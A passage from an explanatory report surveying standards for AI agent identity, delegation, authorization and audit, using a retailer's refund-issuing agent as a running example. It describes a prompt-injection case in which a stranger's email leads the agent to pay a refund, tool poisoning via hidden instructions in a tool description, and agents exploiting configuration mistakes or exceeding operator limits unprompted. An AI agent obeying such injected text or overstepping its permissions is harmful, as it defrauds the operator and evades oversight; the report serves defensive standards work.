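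The concept paper asks how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and which controls limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth and Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), which represents policies as a graph and can change them in response to events. In principle, NGAC could lower the agent's remaining refund limit for the day after each completed refund, although the paper doesn't propose this.

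The project covers agents inside organizations and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first. The retailer's customer-service agent would probably qualify, even though it reads strangers' email, but a shopping agent that a customer sends to the retailer's website would not.

Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, which NIST used to shape the planned project. The number of responses shows strong interest but doesn't mean that respondents agreed on an answer.

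The August post draws on those comments and advises organizations to give each agent its own identity, tied to the user or system that operates it, instead of lending it a person's password. It recommends credentials that expire quickly and permit only what the agent needs. The post also warns of approval fatigue and acknowledges that there may be no standard for this problem. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed in October and uses the IETF draft's name for such systems. Both posts offer advice that NIST will test when it builds the example.

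Another part of NIST, which works on the security of advanced models, was named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the February paper. In documents from October 2026, it is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and "super intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence". The new term doesn't imply that the systems surpass people at everything. An "SI agent" in these documents is a generative model with software that lets it use tools.

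NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. They include limiting each agent to the access its task requires, sending network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expecting that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. That expectation is a good argument against permissive defaults, because an agent could exploit one even without an attacker.

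The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that breaks the operator's limits and that nobody instructed. They count prompt injection as an instruction, so if a stranger's email made the retailer's agent pay a 450-euro refund, the payment would not be a control incident. The same refund could qualify if the agent paid it without any instruction. A company that reported only control incidents would therefore omit the refund caused by the email.

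### Guidance from lists of known attacks

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, lists "excessive agency" among the main risks of applications built on language models. It traces the risk to unnecessary functions, excessive permissions and too much autonomy. A separate OWASP list for agents, from December 2025, includes tool misuse and abuse of identity and privilege. SAFE-MCP is an open catalogue of attack techniques against MCP, with countermeasures. One entry covers tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, as in the earlier `send_reply` example. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) gives design guidance on similar subjects.

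Developers can use these documents to find weaknesses before they build a product, but none of them is a standard that a product can conform to. A supplier could truthfully tell the retailer that it had considered every OWASP risk and still ship a library that runs `issue_refund` without a check. The attack catalogues could be more useful to buyers if somebody turned their entries into repeatable tests.

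### Needs and documents

The table lists each of the retailer's needs with the document that comes closest to meeting it. "Optional" means that the document binds only developers who adopt it or have promised a customer that they will.

| Need | Closest document | Status | Binding force | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | AIMS | Adopted draft | None yet | Finished WIMSE documents beneath it |
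| Delegation | OAuth token exchange | Standard | Optional | A common record of everyone who passed on authority |
| Per-call decision | AuthZEN's Authorization API | Finished | Optional | A duty to ask before each tool call |
| Parameter-level permission | OAuth Rich Authorization Requests | Standard | Optional | Shared fields for common actions |
| Approval | AIMS and the transaction challenge | Adopted draft and newer proposal | None yet | Rules on what the approver must see |
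| Cumulative limits | None | None | None | A way to reserve, confirm and release an amount |
| Defaults | Cyber Resilience Act | Law, with main duties from December 2027 | Manufacturers within its scope | Specific settings for agent software |
| Audit records | AIMS | Adopted draft | None yet | A link to the text that prompted the call |
| Conformance tests | MCP's own test suite | In use | Optional | Tests of whether a framework blocks calls |

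Identity and delegation have the most documents, partly because the people who write them come from companies that have worked on logins for decades. Fewer documents cover what happens after login. An organization could follow every finished document in the table and still pay the stranger, because no document requires anyone to compare the refund with an order.

### How each gap could close

The Agentic AI Foundation and MCP's maintainers could publish a security profile that requires a host to obtain an authorization decision before every `tools/call` message. AuthZEN already supplies the format for these decisions. The profile would also have to specify which facts must come from the host or the tool's server instead of the model. It would not cover tools that a developer writes directly into a framework, so framework makers would need to adopt the same rule.

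**Permissions for particular arguments.** Rich Authorization Requests can contain an amount and a payee, but each service may use different fields. Payment companies could agree on a format through the OpenID Foundation, which already maintains FAPI, an OAuth profile for banks. A permission for one refund might read:

`type: refund; order: 48213; maximum: 450 EUR; payee: original account`

The payment service could ask for such a permission during the task, through the transaction challenge.

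The OAuth group could require the tool's server to supply the facts on the approval screen, so that the approver doesn't have to rely on a reason provided by the agent, as in Rosenberg and White's design. But the payment service may not know whether a parcel arrived, so the retailer would still have to add the delivery record. NIST could test different screens with users as part of its practice guide, because a protocol's text can't show whether people understand what they approve.

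**Cumulative limits.** A policy engine behind AuthZEN's interface can count the refunds it has allowed, but the interface has no message for reporting which ones succeeded, so the engine may count refunds whose payment failed. The OpenID Foundation could add messages to reserve part of a budget and later confirm or release it. For a limit within one service, the payment company could more simply enforce a daily cap for each agent, because it knows which refunds went through. This works only if the token identifies the agent. AIMS puts the agent's identity in the token, but Hardt's modes that use a person server withhold it from the tool's server.

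None of the identity proposals specifies a framework's default behavior for tools that no rule mentions. MCP's maintainers could set this default for their development kits, and the European standards bodies could set it for products under the Cyber Resilience Act. NIST's practice guide could include a complete configuration for its example, which other organizations could copy.

**Audit records.** AIMS requires logs that reveal tampering, but such a log could still omit the email that led to a refund. An individual draft on WIMSE's June list, which covers signed records of agents' authorization, might be a starting point. The signed record could include a digest of the material the model had read. An investigator could then check the digest against the retailer's copy, and the payment company would not need to receive customers' messages. Booth and colleagues list tracking the sources of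 prompts and data as an area of interest, so NIST could try this approach in its laboratory.

MCP's maintainers publish conformance tests for clients and servers. They could add one that checks that a tool does not run when the policy service fails, like the five-step test in the previous section. The OpenID Foundation has certified login products for years and could also certify enforcement points that use AuthZEN. Until then, the quickest way to make one test common is for large buyers, such as governments, to require it in their contracts.

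### Extending OAuth or starting again

Lombardo, who helped write AIMS, argues that agents face an "assembly gap" more than a lack of standards. Companies already run OAuth servers, and security researchers have spent years finding attacks on them. A new protocol would need new software and would probably repeat some old mistakes. Lombardo points to OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake, which now accept short-lived workload credentials in place of static keys. That is good evidence that the approach works when a company's own software connects to a supplier, but not that the same credentials can be used to control which refunds an agent may make.

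Hardt's case for a new protocol begins with identity. In OAuth, each authorization server traditionally assigns its own client identifiers, so GitHub doesn't recognize the one Google gives an agent. Agents find services while they work and can't register with each in advance. Hardt adds that existing workload identities operate within one enterprise and don't help an agent that works across organizations.

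Recent OAuth work partly addresses this argument. A client can now use a web address as its identifier with many authorization servers, as MCP recommends. Carleton's draft would let an authorization server accept a hosted agent the first time it appears. But these additions are in separate documents, which a developer has to combine correctly. AIMS draws on the work of several standards groups, and Lombardo lists four more drafts for needs that AIMS exposed. Combining all these documents could eventually become harder than learning a new protocol.

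Hardt's design has its own coordination problem. A tool's server can start by checking only agents' signatures, which requires no other new service, but the more useful modes require person servers that people choose and tool owners trust. A payment company has little reason to support these servers until its customers use them, and customers gain little from them until payment companies support them. OAuth avoids much of this problem because its authorization servers already exist.

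For agents inside a company, extending OAuth looks better than replacing it. The retailer controls its agent and its employees' accounts, and it can require its suppliers to accept a particular token. OAuth lacks checks on amounts, history and defaults, but a new protocol would lack them too, so replacing OAuth would only delay adding them.

The case for something new is stronger when a customer's own agent asks the retailer for a refund. The retailer didn't deploy that agent and may have no relationship with the company that runs it. In its August post, NIST says organizations may struggle even to distinguish such an agent from its user, especially if the user has shared a password. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes an IETF group, Web Bot Auth, that is developing signatures for automated visitors to websites. The retailer could use a signature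 to identify the service that sent the agent, but not to check whether the customer had asked for the refund. Hardt's person server could supply that consent. Trials between unrelated companies would show whether it does so better than an extended OAuth, but NIST's first project doesn't include them.
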